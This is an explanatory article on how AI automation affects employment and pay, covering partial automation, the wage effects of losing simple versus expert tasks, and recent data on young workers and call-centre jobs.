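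Firms already share language models in this way. They can pay for each use of a general-purpose model instead of building their own, so the 23% figure probably understates how much text-based work is worth automating. They still have to connect the model to their records and give it the right information, which the MIT researchers did for the models in their survey. Mertens and colleagues warn that this can be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. They cite 2024 work by Fleming and colleagues on these "last-mile" costs, which could hold back smaller firms especially.

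Firms also lose efficiency while they reorganise. Thompson told the Brookings audience that AI makes writing code faster but can make reviewing it harder, and that the gains and losses have roughly cancelled out so far. He cited research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on manufacturers whose productivity fell when they adopted AI and later recovered. His own group found a similar pattern in the profit margins of large American companies outside the technology sector. A firm may therefore take years to cut jobs after AI becomes good enough to do the work.

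### Partial automation

Employers can also give AI part of a task and leave the rest to a person. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run. Each gain in accuracy costs more as accuracy approaches 100%, and eventually costs more than the labour it saves.

To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues combined experiments on the cost of training vision models with a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy their tasks require. They applied the results to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. For firms that build their own systems, about 11% of the pay for these tasks went to work that was worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when all firms could use one system, and firms that adopted it typically automated most of the task.

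Thompson described an insurance company that wanted AI to estimate the cost of car damage from photographs. The company could not make the system as accurate as its staff without a huge amount of extra data. Instead, it had AI fill in a form and a person correct its mistakes, such as reading glare as a broken windscreen. Thompson said this made the process eight to ten times as efficient.

That is a success for human–AI collaboration, but it doesn't necessarily protect jobs. If the number of claims stayed the same, the company would need only about an eighth to a tenth as much labour for this task. Partial automation still requires some workers, and how many depends on whether lower costs bring in more work.

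It may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that teams of people and computers played better chess and Go than either did alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. They suggest that the same may be happening in customer service. Li and colleagues' cost argument is strongest when each firm has to pay for higher accuracy itself, but when the developer of a general-purpose model pays for the improvement, every customer gets it.

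### Why losing tasks can raise or lower pay

Most jobs combine text-based tasks with others that AI cannot yet do. Li and colleagues count an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation in the O*NET database. An employer that automates six of those tasks still needs people for the rest, though perhaps fewer.

According to Autor and Thompson, automation's effect on workers' pay depends on which tasks remain. If computers take over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise. Fewer people qualify for it, and those who do can earn more. If computers take over the expert parts, more people can do the job, and pay tends to fall.

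Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the difference. Forty years ago, both had jobs full of routine tasks that computers seemed likely to take over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left difficult reconciliations to people. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39%, while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory systems took over tracking and price calculations, leaving mainly counting and stocking shelves. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13%, while their employment rose by 175%.

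Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in an occupation's task descriptions. When the required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction. Occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay.

This makes early warning less useful. An accounting clerk in 1980 who correctly predicted that computers would take over much of the job might have left an occupation whose pay was about to rise. Autor and Thompson write that AI's capabilities improve fairly predictably but that the labour market is still hard to forecast, because nobody knows which tasks AI will remain unable to do or how important those tasks will be.

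They also reject the idea that workers in the past could usually see automation coming and train for more skilled work. Handloom weavers spent years learning their trade, and factories wiped it out fairly quickly after 1815. When new kinds of expertise do appear, they usually don't benefit the people whose skills have become obsolete.

A rising tide could also shorten the period in which some workers gain from automation. For decades, computers did the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job but not the expert part. If AI becomes good at the simple and expert parts of a text-based job within a few years of each other, higher pay for the remaining work may not last long.

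### What employment data show so far

Employment figures cannot show whether AI's capabilities are advancing as a tide or a wave, because job losses also depend on when employers adopt AI. A sudden leap in AI's abilities may cause only gradual job losses if firms adopt it slowly, while steady progress may cause sudden losses if AI becomes cheaper than workers for many firms at once. The figures can show which workers were affected first, although it is hard to separate AI's effects from those of other causes.

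*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. The researchers followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They used GPT-4 ratings to sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

They found that the number of jobs in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

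Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Thompson's picture of workers watching the water rise does not fit this pattern well. People already in an exposed job may notice little change, while those who would have joined them are not hired. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022 had to choose a field before ChatGPT was released and look for work after hiring had slowed.

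The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This suggests that AI played a part, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured its effect. The gap between more and less exposed occupations had already opened somewhat before ChatGPT. It shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

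So far, employers have adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay. Autor and Thompson had instead predicted that AI would take over the basic programming that makes junior software engineers valuable, lowering their pay but possibly letting more people into the field. The ADP results cover many occupations and only a few years, so they don't refute the theory, but they look more like a fall in demand for beginners than an opening of the profession.

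In contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found little effect. It used the US government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. The unemployment rate of recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result.

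Both findings could be correct, because a graduate who cannot get a software job but finds work in a shop is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but is not counted as unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the household survey is too small to track young workers in exposed occupations precisely. The ADP sample includes too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

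*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) announced a public dashboard that will update the paper's main results every month, which might give future entrants more notice. Unlike success rates, these figures would show what employers are doing, but only after they have started.

Call centres are a good place to look for a sudden switch, because many of their workers do similar tasks. The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* says a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with AI. By its account, firms still employ people mainly because AI isn't reliable enough and customers prefer a human. A few companies dismissed their staff and soon had to rehire them, presumably because they had overestimated AI.

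Global call-centre employment has fallen gradually so far. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter in data going back to 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

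Some countries are still adding jobs. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that an industry group in the Philippines counted 1.68 million workers in June, up 4%. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI may help firms move work abroad by reducing language barriers. If so, AI could reduce call-centre jobs in one country and increase them in another.

Such places have more to lose if a sudden switch comes. Thompson worries most about cities that depend on a single service, because their workers would all need new jobs at once. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it studied moved to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, software or data. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and much of that work is also text-based.
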